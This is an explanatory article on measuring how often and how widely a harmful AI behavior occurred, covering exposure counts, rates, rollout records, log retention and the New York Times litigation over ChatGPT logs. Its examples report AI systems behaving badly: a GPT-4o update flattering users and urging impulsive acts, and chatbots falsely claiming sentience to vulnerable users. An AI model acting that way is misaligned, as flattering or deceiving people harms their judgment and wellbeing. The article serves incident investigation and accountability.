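# Estimating how often and how widely a harmful AI model behavior occurred

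## What is being counted: exposure, occurrence and harm

A behavioral incident is an episode in which a deployed AI model wrote or did something wrong while the service itself ran normally. These incidents mostly involve large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Developers revise these models often, and a revision can make a model flatter people it should contradict or give out dangerous instructions it used to withhold. Once an incident is noticed, the developer, and often a regulator or a court, wants to know how many people used the faulty model, how often it misbehaved and what harm resulted.

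OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such episode. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it eager to please users, even by validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, although nothing had crashed. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the company's account to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service goes down, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug".

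### Why an outage is easier to size

Engineers have an established way to measure the size of an outage. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large services, defines availability as the share of requests that succeed. A system that receives 2.5 million requests in a day and aims for 99.99 percent availability can fail up to 250 of them and still meet that target. Failed requests usually leave an error in the log, so engineers mostly just need to count the errors. A chatbot's dangerous answer leaves no error, because the server logs a success when it delivers the text.

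The fault also doesn't appear every time. A language model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get a sound answer once and a harmful one the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests were refused in some runs and fully or partially answered in others. Some of this variation came from changing the temperature, but roughly 13 to 24 percent of requests still got mixed results with the temperature fixed at its highest setting. Commercial models are far larger and may be more consistent, but an investigator can still learn little from a single test of a prompt about how often it produced harmful answers in service.

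Then someone has to decide which answers were harmful. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to score 360 AI replies to invented mental-health prompts. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers commonly treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable level. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and interviews showed that the differences came from clinical philosophies that each psychiatrist could defend. Three raters are a small panel, and these judgments are unusually contested; raters would agree more easily about a wrong drug dose. But adding raters might not help, because the psychiatrists disagreed about what a good reply is.

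### One invented incident in numbers

*Exposure* is the people, conversations or requests that the faulty model could have affected. An *occurrence* is an instance in which the model produced the harmful behavior. *Harm* is damage to a person or thing that resulted from an occurrence. Counts of the three can differ by orders of magnitude.

Suppose a developer updates its chatbot and withdraws the update a week later. During that week, the exposure window, 10 million people use the faulty version. When someone asks how much of a common painkiller is safe, it sometimes gives a daily maximum that is too high. Of these users, 100,000 ask about the dose. They receive 200,000 replies on the subject, of which 10,000 (5 percent) contain the wrong maximum. Some people get more than one wrong reply, so the 10,000 replies reach 7,500 people. Of them, 1,500 take the larger dose, and 15 of those suffer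 liver damage.

| What the investigator counts | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| People using the faulty version | 10,000,000 | Exposure, drawn widely |
| People who asked about the dose | 100,000 | Exposure, drawn narrowly |
| Replies with the wrong maximum | 10,000 | Occurrence |
| People who received such a reply | 7,500 | Occurrence, by person |
| People who took the larger dose | 1,500 | A step between occurrence and harm |
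| People with liver damage | 15 | Harm |

A newspaper could report that the fault "affected" any of these numbers of people, because the word is vague enough to cover all of them, even though the largest is more than 600,000 times the smallest.

The first four rows of the table concern events on the developer's own servers, where records may survive. The last two concern what people did at home, and an investigator with no reports of that has to assume what share of people acted. Research gives no single figure for this share. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,302 people in the UK each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships reported following its advice. So did 59.5 percent of a control group who had only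 chatted about hobbies, which suggests that "following advice" included some very minor actions.

When money is at stake, people are less easily swayed, or at least their behavior is easier to observe. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) asked participants how much of a possible £97 prize they would give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody, and neither kind of advice changed what people did. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found an intermediate result. Among 400 South Korean employees who saw an AI recommendation for their pension portfolios, the typical person who made changes carried out about half of the recommended adjustment.

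None of these experiments tested dangerous medical advice, so none provides the right figure for the painkiller. The invented case assumes that 20 percent of people acted on the advice. If 75 percent did, 5,625 of the same 7,500 people would have taken the larger dose and, at the same injury rate, about 56 would have liver damage. The investigator also cannot assume that a doctor would catch the mistake. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a poll by the health-policy organization KFF in which about 42 percent of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional.

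### Units, denominators and periods

An investigator has to divide a count of bad replies by something to get a rate. The *unit of counting* is what one count stands for, such as a message, a conversation, a user in a week, an image or a person depicted. *Prevalence* is the share of units, in a stated population and period, that show the behavior. Suppose the 10 million users held 50 million conversations during the week and received 200 million replies. Of those conversations, 120,000 touched on the painkiller's dose, and 8,000 of those contained a wrong reply.

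| Unit | As a share of all use | As a share of use about the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 10,000 of 200 million = 0.005% | 10,000 of 200,000 = 5% |
| Conversation | 8,000 of 50 million = 0.016% | 8,000 of 120,000 = 6.7% |
| User in the week | 7,500 of 10 million = 0.075% | 7,500 of 100,000 = 7.5% |

The largest percentage in the table is 1,500 times the smallest, although both describe the same events. A company's press office will prefer the figure at the top left and a plaintiff's lawyer the one at the bottom right, and both figures are correct. The left column describes the service as a whole, while the right column shows how likely the model was to mislead a person who asked about the painkiller.

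Rates per user are higher than rates per message because one bad reply among many is enough to count the user. If each of *n* replies is bad independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.09 percent, a person who receives 10 replies has a 0.9 percent chance of getting at least one bad reply, and a person who receives 100 has an 8.6 percent chance. In practice, bad replies cluster in the same conversations, so the share of users affected is lower than the formula gives. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 0.09 percent of the model's replies contained potentially harmful advice, but 22 of the 2,302 participants, or 0.96 percent, received at least one such reply. Each participant had a single conversation, so the rate per conversation and the rate per person were the same. In a product that people use every day, those two rates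 would differ, and the difference would be larger over a month than over a week.

Heavy users count for more than light users in a rate per message. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in measuring outages of Google's office software, where the most active users are often 1,000 times as active as the least active and so count 1,000 times as much in a success rate per request. The paper's solution was to calculate the working and failing minutes for each user. Some people use chatbots heavily too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people, an average of more than 20,000 each. In a rate per message, a person with 20,000 messages counts as much as a thousand people with 20 messages each.

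More obvious mistakes come from confusing the population or period a figure covers. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports the use of ChatGPT for healthcare in three ways: more than 5 percent of all messages, one in four of over 800 million regular users each week, and more than 40 million people each day. The weekly figure is about 200 million people, five times the daily one, although both describe the same kind of use. All three figures are worldwide, but Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* presented the daily figure as a count of Americans.

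The most common confusion is reading a measure of exposure as a failure rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is the share of users who brought such distress to the model, not the rate at which it answered them badly. Reading it as a failure rate would be like counting all 100,000 people who asked about the painkiller as misled.

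### Potential harm and observed harm

Definitions differ on whether an AI incident requires actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm. It calls events that could plausibly have led to harm "AI hazards", a category that includes near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both. If each reply is counted separately, the painkiller fault produced a handful of incidents under the OECD definition and 10,000 under Wei and Heim's. The UK trial provides a clear example of near misses. The model produced harmful replies, but a filter caught them and had the model write new ones, so no participant saw the harmful versions.

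Social media companies faced this problem earlier. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defined the total impact of bad content as the number of times people view it multiplied by the impact of each view, and conceded that views are easy to count but impact is hard to gauge. Facebook (2019) then argued for measuring prevalence because it includes harmful posts that nobody had detected or reported. That is a good reason to use prevalence, but it doesn't measure the impact of each view. Someone reading chatbot logs has much the same problem. They can count the bad replies and grade how dangerous each one looks, which gives *potential harm*, but they need evidence of what happened afterward to establish *observed harm*.

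Transcripts seldom record the harm that follows a conversation. A person who takes too much of a painkiller on a chatbot's advice has little reason to return and report the result, and a person who never learns that the advice was wrong cannot report it. A log with no sign of injury is therefore weak evidence that nobody was harmed. For this reason, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, treat the harm visible in Claude conversations as a probable lower bound.

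Moore and colleagues instead began with people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, then obtained their chat logs. Journalists had already corroborated the events for some of these people. This method gives much better evidence of harm, but it lacks the denominator needed to estimate how common that harm is among all users. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages to these 19 people. That percentage does not generalize to ordinary users, because the researchers selected logs from people who reported harm.

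### What an estimate has to state

Anyone who publishes a figure for a behavioral incident should give six things with it:

- the behavior, defined closely enough for a second reader to apply the definition
- the unit of counting
- the population, including which products, countries and subjects it takes in
- the period
- the method by which someone found and labeled the cases
- the uncertainty, with a note of which errors it covers

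People are most likely to leave out the method, and a change in method can look like a change in what is being measured. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) records a rise in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, which the company attributed to better training in labeling rather than an increase in the content itself.

A complete statement about the painkiller fault might read as follows. During the seven days of the faulty update, an estimated 5 percent of all replies to questions about the drug's dose in the developer's consumer app, worldwide, gave a daily maximum above the one on the label. Two pharmacists read a random sample of 2,000 replies to such questions and found 100 wrong. The 95 percent confidence interval, which reflects only sampling error, is about 4 to 6 percent. But if 40 of the 100 wrong replies also told the user to check the packet,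 and the pharmacists decided to excuse them, the estimate would fall to 3 percent, which is outside the interval, even though the sample is the same.

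## Working out who was served the faulty version, and when

The invented painkiller fault had a convenient exposure window. One update reached everybody at once, and seven days later the developer took it back from everybody at once. Real releases are messier. A company serves several models through several products, changes each on its own schedule and often tries a new version on a few users first, so some people may meet a fault for an hour and others for a month. An investigator with access to the company's records can rebuild the exposure in four steps:

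1. List every change that could have altered the model's behavior, including changes that nobody expected to matter.
2. Date each change separately for each product, region, model and client version (the client is the app or program on the user's side).
3. Use those dates and conditions to mark each request in the logs as exposed or not.
4. Add up the exposed requests over time, then count the people who sent them.

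Two of the most detailed public examples come from Anthropic, which explained why its Claude models got worse in the late summer of 2025 and why its programming tool got worse in the spring of 2026. Neither episode was dangerous. Claude wrote poorer code and lost track of what it was doing, but an investigator would use the same method to work out who was exposed, and when, if it had been giving out wrong drug doses.

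### Listing the changes

In both of Anthropic's episodes, the fault lay outside the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), though people tend to suspect new weights when behavior changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced that spring's complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits programs, and two related products.

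| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons (medium instead of high "effort") | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who kept the default |
| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Anyone using those models in the product |

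Dates alone would give the wrong count, because the first fault affected users who kept the medium default, as most did, but not those who had chosen high effort. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, checked the effort setting for a user who had submitted five transcripts. He found high effort on every request in the company's usage records, so he ruled out the new default. He pointed instead to a feature that let the model decide how much to reason on each turn. That feature is not among the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem, so the published list may be incomplete.

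The 2025 faults sat deeper in the machinery. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs:

- A routing error sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long ones.
- A wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes made the model drop the most probable next word.

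Engineers unknowingly hid the compiler fault in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. The fault reached users in August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround. The investigator needs the removal date, not the date the faulty code was written. The removal date is slightly uncertain because the postmortem gives August 25 in one passage and August 26 in another.

The windows also differed by model. Stray characters appeared in Opus 4 and 4.1 from August 25 to 28, but in Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic rolled back the change behind the compiler fault on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and on September 12 for Opus 3. Its engineers never reproduced that fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. A careful count would give one total for confirmed exposure to this fault and a larger one that includes Sonnet 4. There are more combinations to check now,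 because Claude ran on three kinds of chip in 2025 and now runs on four, as Willison (2026) reports from a video Anthropic made for investors.

When the cause does lie in training, the period to count depends on when the affected model versions were in use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which its models mentioned goblins more and more often. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting but had started training before OpenAI found the cause. A count that stopped when the personality was retired would have missed GPT-5.5.

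### Partial releases and slow rollbacks

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a change to perhaps 1 percent of traffic, then 10 percent, then everyone, watching for problems along the way. In an A/B test, a random share of users gets one variant and the rest get another. Two people using the same product on the same day can therefore get different versions, and the investigator needs the company's assignment records to determine who got which.

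Outsiders can sometimes see a rollout in their own files. In March 2026, Claude Code began hiding the text of the model's reasoning. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) measured the change in 6,852 session files from one programmer. Claude Code hid 1.5 percent of reasoning blocks on March 5, 25 percent on March 7, 58 percent on March 8 and all of them from March 12. If Anthropic had switched whole accounts, this programmer's share would have jumped from zero to 100 percent. The gradual rise suggests that Anthropic assigned sessions or requests separately, or that the programmer's copies of the software updated at different times.

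A model's name may not identify the version either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), paying ChatGPT users who chose GPT-5.6 Sol got a new version from August 6, 2026, while people who chose the same name in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, still got the July version. Similarly, a customer's location may not show where their requests were processed. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) announced that customers of Amazon's cloud could have their requests processed in any supported region. If a fault affected only one region's servers, the investigator would have to look up where each request ran.

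Rollbacks take time too. Engineers deployed the fix for the routing error on September 4, and the notice on Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), gave that date as the end of the error. The later postmortem shows that the fix did not fully reach Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud until September 16, or Amazon's until September 18.

If the fault is in software that customers install, each customer remains exposed until they upgrade. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models, broke a cost-saving feature for some companies using Claude Code. The answers were still correct, but daily spending doubled or tripled for the customers who reported the problem. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) date the incident from July 4 to July 10, but a company that never installed the corrected version would have kept overpaying after that.

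Claude Code also runs on the user's machine, and Anthropic tied two of its 2026 fixes to particular versions. Anthropic's dated release log (2026) gives the earliest day a user could have had each fix, but not when they installed it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who still found the brevity instruction after Anthropic had announced its removal. The user may have had an outdated copy, or Anthropic may not have removed the instruction completely.

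### Adding up the exposed requests

To mark a request as exposed, an investigator needs its time, product, exact model version, settings, client version and server. For the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, the log must also link the requests in a session, so that the investigator can find a gap of more than an hour and mark every request after it.

The sum itself is simple:

exposed requests = Σ (requests in a period × share of them that met the fault)

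The figures Anthropic published about the routing error show why the periods matter, but they aren't complete enough to calculate a total. The error initially affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

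The table below fills the gaps with invented figures. It assumes a steady million Sonnet 4 requests a day on Anthropic's own platform, with a constant 0.8 percent of them affected until August 28, an average of 5 percent during the surge, and 1 percent while the fix spread.

| Period in 2025 | Days | Share misrouted | Misrouted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5 to 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 192,000 |
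| August 29 to September 4 | 7 | 5% | 350,000 |
| September 5 to 16 | 12 | 1% | 120,000 |
| Whole window | 43 | 1.5% | 662,000 |

Applying the worst hour's 16 percent to all 43 days would give 6.9 million misrouted requests, about ten times too many. Starting the count on August 29, when complaints surged, would miss 192,000 requests, or 29 percent of the total. The total depends most on the average rate assumed during the surge. It falls to 452,000 at 2 percent and rises to about a million at 10 percent, so an investigator with limited time should get the hourly logs for the week of the surge first.

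Applying the rates from Anthropic's platform to other companies' clouds would badly overstate exposure. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud. On Google's, it affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests between August 27 and September 16, which is less than 1/2,000 of even the initial rate on Anthropic's platform.

### From requests to people

Anthropic reported that about 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A fault in 0.8 percent of requests can affect that many people because users send many requests. If the system routes each request independently, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30 percent chance of at least one misrouting (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). By the same formula, someone who sent two requests in the worst hour, when 16 percent were misrouted, had a 29 percent chance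 (1 − 0.84²).

Forty-five requests can be a small amount of work in Claude Code, because one typed prompt may trigger many requests. The files that benvanik analyzed contain 119,341 requests for March 2026 and 5,701 typed prompts, or about 21 requests per prompt. The files come from an exceptionally heavy user who ran many sessions at once, so the ratio is probably lower for most people.

The calculation also assumes that every user sends the same number of requests. If 90 percent of users instead send 5 and 10 percent send 405, the average is still 45, but the share of users reached drops from 30 to 13 percent because many of the misrouted requests come from the same heavy users. An investigator should therefore apply the formula to each user's own count.

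Requests were not routed independently. Anthropic described the routing as "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 45 requests, split into three conversations of 15, and 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted. The expected number of misrouted requests is 360 out of 45,000 whether or not routing is sticky, but the number of people who get them depends heavily on how sticky it is.

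| When the system picks a server | Misrouted requests | People reached | Misrouted requests per person reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh for every request | 360 | 303 | 1.2 |
| Once per conversation | 360 | 24 | 15 |
| Once per person | 360 | 8 | 45 |

Anthropic's system fell between these extremes, because a follow-up was likely but not certain to reach the same server. The 30 percent figure hints at where. Someone who held one 15-request conversation on each of the window's 43 days would have sent 645 requests. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, 99.4 percent of such people would have met the fault if each request had been routed independently. If the system had picked a server once per conversation, 29 percent would have met it, with an average of about 18 misrouted requests each.

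If most Claude Code users were that active, the 30 percent figure suggests that the fault was heavily concentrated among some of them. But many may have used the tool only a few times or chosen models other than Sonnet 4, and Anthropic did not publish how many misrouted messages each user had. Those counts would be useful for a harmful behavior, because people may be less likely to notice a bad reply if their whole conversation runs on the faulty version and they never see a good reply that contradicts it.

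### Complaints, tests and the search for one cause

Investigators often learn of a fault from complaints, but the date of the first complaint is an unreliable guide to when the fault began. Anthropic received some complaints in early August 2025, soon after the routing error began, but could not distinguish them from the usual ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that developers were widely sharing bad examples by late August, about three weeks after the error began. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. People notice obvious faults sooner, such as the flattery in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI began to withdraw within three days. A slightly wrong drug dose could go unnoticed for much longer.

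The known window also tends to grow as an investigation continues, so early public figures for exposure are best read as minimums. Anthropic first reported a 56.5-hour problem with Opus 4 and 4.1 (Willison, 2025). On September 9 it added problems lasting almost a month for Sonnet 4 and a shorter period for Haiku 3.5, and three days later it added Opus 3.

A company's own tests may not show when the fault began either, because staff can be using a different setup from the public. In 2026, two unrelated experiments at Anthropic hid the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. One involved message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. If the display experiment also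 protected most command-line users among the public, counting every session resumed after an hour as exposed would give too high a total.

To people outside the company, Anthropic's three changes looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Yet by the company's dates, none of them was active from April 11 to 15, at least for people with up-to-date software. benvanik proposed that the decline had one main cause, a reduction in reasoning that the company had concealed by hiding the reasoning text. But in the same files, Claude's file reads per edit had already fallen from 6.6 to 2.8 between mid-February and March 7, mostly before the first of the three changes. The release of Opus 4.6 in February might explain that drop, or the programmer's tasks might have changed, and one person's files aren't enough to tell which.

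Sometimes investigators find no main cause. OpenAI's Codex team looked into similar complaints about its tool and found no large fault that would explain a steady decline, only a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behavior, some of them encouraged by new features (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). In such cases the investigator has to work out when each small fault was active and check for overlaps. Between March 26 and April 7, 2026, for example, two of Anthropic's faults could affect the same Claude Code session if it was left idle on the default setting, so adding the two totals would count its requests twice.

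## Which records survive: retention limits, zero-retention customers and legal holds

Once investigators know when each product ran a faulty version, they need the conversations from that period, but many may no longer exist. Developers delete some conversations on a schedule, and users delete others. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer never stores their conversations.

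### What a useful log contains

Besides the details that date a request and tie it to the faulty version, an investigator needs five things to count harmful replies and the people who received them:

- the prompt, with the earlier turns of the conversation
- the output
- the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a developer or business customer places ahead of the user's words
- any tool calls (searches, file edits and other actions the model takes through software) and their results
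- a pseudonymous user ID, a code that links one person's requests without naming the person

The chat text often survives when other records of a session do not. This is a serious gap for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one session. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) re-created coding sessions by having a second model imitate the tools. At first, the re-created sessions passed for real ones in only 11.6 percent of tests. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce, after the imitating model received more information, including the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool calls. An investigator who has only the chat text lacks the information needed to re-create sessions this accurately.

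OpenAI and Google both keep some chats after removing the link to the user's account. Investigators can still use those chats to measure how often replies were wrong, but not how many people received wrong answers.

Old logs are also hard to search. In a December 2025 court brief, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses conversations for long-term storage, after which only limited details, such as the creation date, are searchable. To find every chat that mentioned a particular painkiller, the company would have to decompress and process billions of conversations. Picking a random sample by date and decompressing only that is more practical.

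### How long developers keep conversations

The consumer terms below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat FAQ*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's *Gemini* page and the March 2025 version of its privacy guide, Google (2025). The limit for Gemini's temporary chats comes from Gadget Review's *Google Gemini Gets Smarter (And More Private) With New Chat Features*.

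| Consumer chats | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Not used for training | Up to 72 hours |
| Chats flagged or reviewed | Longer if security or the law requires it | If flagged, text up to 2 years and classifier scores up to 7 | If a person reviewed them, up to 3 years, even after the user deletes them |
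| De-identified copies | Can outlast deletion | Up to 5 years, if the user allows training | Reviewed chats only |

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all opt out of having their chats used for training, but the effect on records differs. ChatGPT and Claude users who opt out still have a saved history on the company's servers. Under Google's 2025 terms, Gemini users opted out by turning off activity storage, after which Google kept new chats for only 72 hours.

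Anthropic's longer retention limits for flagged chats help less than they seem to, because its classifiers flag violations of its usage policy. Someone who asks an ordinary question about a painkiller and gets a wrong answer has not violated that policy.

Businesses usually reach the models through an API, which lets their own software send requests. OpenAI removes API prompts and outputs from its logs after 30 days. Anthropic also deletes them within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, policy enforcement and special agreements, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

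### When someone finds the fault late

Suppose a fault begins on day 1, the developer keeps logs for 30 days, and someone notices the fault on day 50. Only the logs from days 21 to 50 survive. If engineers fix the fault that day but the company takes ten more days to stop deleting logs, the investigator can examine only 20 of the 50 faulty days.

Losing logs matters most when the failure rate has changed over time. The earlier estimate for Anthropic's routing error, which used invented traffic figures, came to 662,000 misrouted requests over 43 days. An investigator who started on the last of those days with 30 days of logs would have lost August 5 to 17. The surviving logs would contain 558,000 misrouted requests, or 18,600 a day. Applying that average to the 13 missing days gives a total of about 800,000, which is 21 percent too high because the surge happened on days the logs still covered.

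Saved chats in ChatGPT and Claude have no 30-day limit, so an investigator may have consumer app records for the whole exposure window but API records for only the last month. Using the app's failure rate to estimate the missing API weeks would be risky, because businesses write their own system prompts and their users ask different questions.

### Customers whose conversations nobody stores

Under a *zero data retention* contract, the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the company never logs what these customers send or receive through the covered parts of its API, so an investigator has nothing to read, however soon they start. These customers probably differ from the rest, since organizations with sensitive data, such as hospitals, have the most reason to want such a contract.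 A wrong painkiller dose could therefore do the most damage in the traffic that OpenAI cannot check.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required customers with zero data retention to accept 30 days of storage when they use its most capable models, the Mythos class. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work.

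Anthropic wrote this rule to catch misuse by customers, but the same records could help measure a fault in the model. An investigator would still need permission to see them. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can, but only through a controlled process that records every access. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the stored data stays with Amazon or Google.

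### The New York Times case

A *legal hold* is a duty to preserve records because of litigation or an investigation, including records that would otherwise be deleted. The best-documented example for chatbot logs is the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, which other news organizations later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their articles, which is much the same problem as measuring how often a harmful behavior occurred.

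In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. On May 13, after OpenAI still had not said whether it would voluntarily set deleted chats aside, Wang's *Order* (2025) required it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete.

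The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers. It exempted the Enterprise and Edu plans and customers with zero data retention.

OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that the order made it disregard its commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and institutions. It also argued that it already had tens of billions of chats, so the deleted ones would add little. In a second *Order* (2025), Wang replied that this was true only if deleted chats resembled the ones OpenAI kept. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for that reason.

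Wang's point matters just as much for harmful behavior. People may be more likely to delete a conversation about suicide or an embarrassing illness than one about a recipe. Wang encouraged the parties to propose a way to check whether the deleted chats differed from the rest, and an incident investigator should make the same comparison if any deleted chats survive.

The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) reports that OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to preserve data from certain listed accounts.

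In October 2025, OpenAI said it still held some user data from that April to September. A GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter its users for several days that April, so deleted conversations from those days may still exist. But only a small legal and security team can access them, and only to meet legal obligations, so OpenAI's safety researchers could not use them to measure the flattery.

#### The 20 million chats

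The two sides also disagreed about how many chats the news organizations could see. The organizations first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked the court for 120 million and finally accepted 20 million. OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, while the news organizations wanted the whole sample.

The news organizations themselves estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of chats involved their content, which comes to 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample. OpenAI argued that handing over the rest would expose private conversations for no good reason. Its de-identification process removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but not medical details or trading strategies. The company also cited AOL's 2006 release of search queries from 650,000 anonymized users, after which two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI proposed to find the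 relevant chats by searching for terms and matching passages, and to study the others with classifiers.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats in the sample, Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026, and OpenAI complied. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Stein agreed that even chats without any copied articles could matter to OpenAI's fair use defense. He also noted that the sample was far smaller than the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, and that the company had removed identifying information.

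An incident investigator would also need chats that don't match a search, because harmful replies can be worded in ways nobody thought to search for. But reviewers could check a few thousand of these chats on the developer's premises, which would expose far fewer people than handing over 20 million.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, but postponed a decision on whether to punish the company for deleting data (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The news organizations claim that OpenAI destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued.

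In July the news outlets suing OpenAI filed a new request for sanctions, in which they also accused the company of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports their claim that an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicts the company's earlier statements. If the outlets are right, outsiders should be cautious about accepting a developer's word that its logs are too hard to search. OpenAI's own running account, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, listed no ruling on the request as of late November 2026, and the two sides were still disputing whether the use of the articles was fair.

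### When researchers may study only some users

Even when a developer has the records, its privacy rules may restrict which ones its researchers can use. For its 2026 study of simulated deployments, OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from people who allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. The study predicted how often new models would misbehave, and its predictions typically differed from the rates OpenAI later measured by a factor of 1.5. Those rates also came from consenting users, so the comparison cannot show whether the predictions hold for everyone else.

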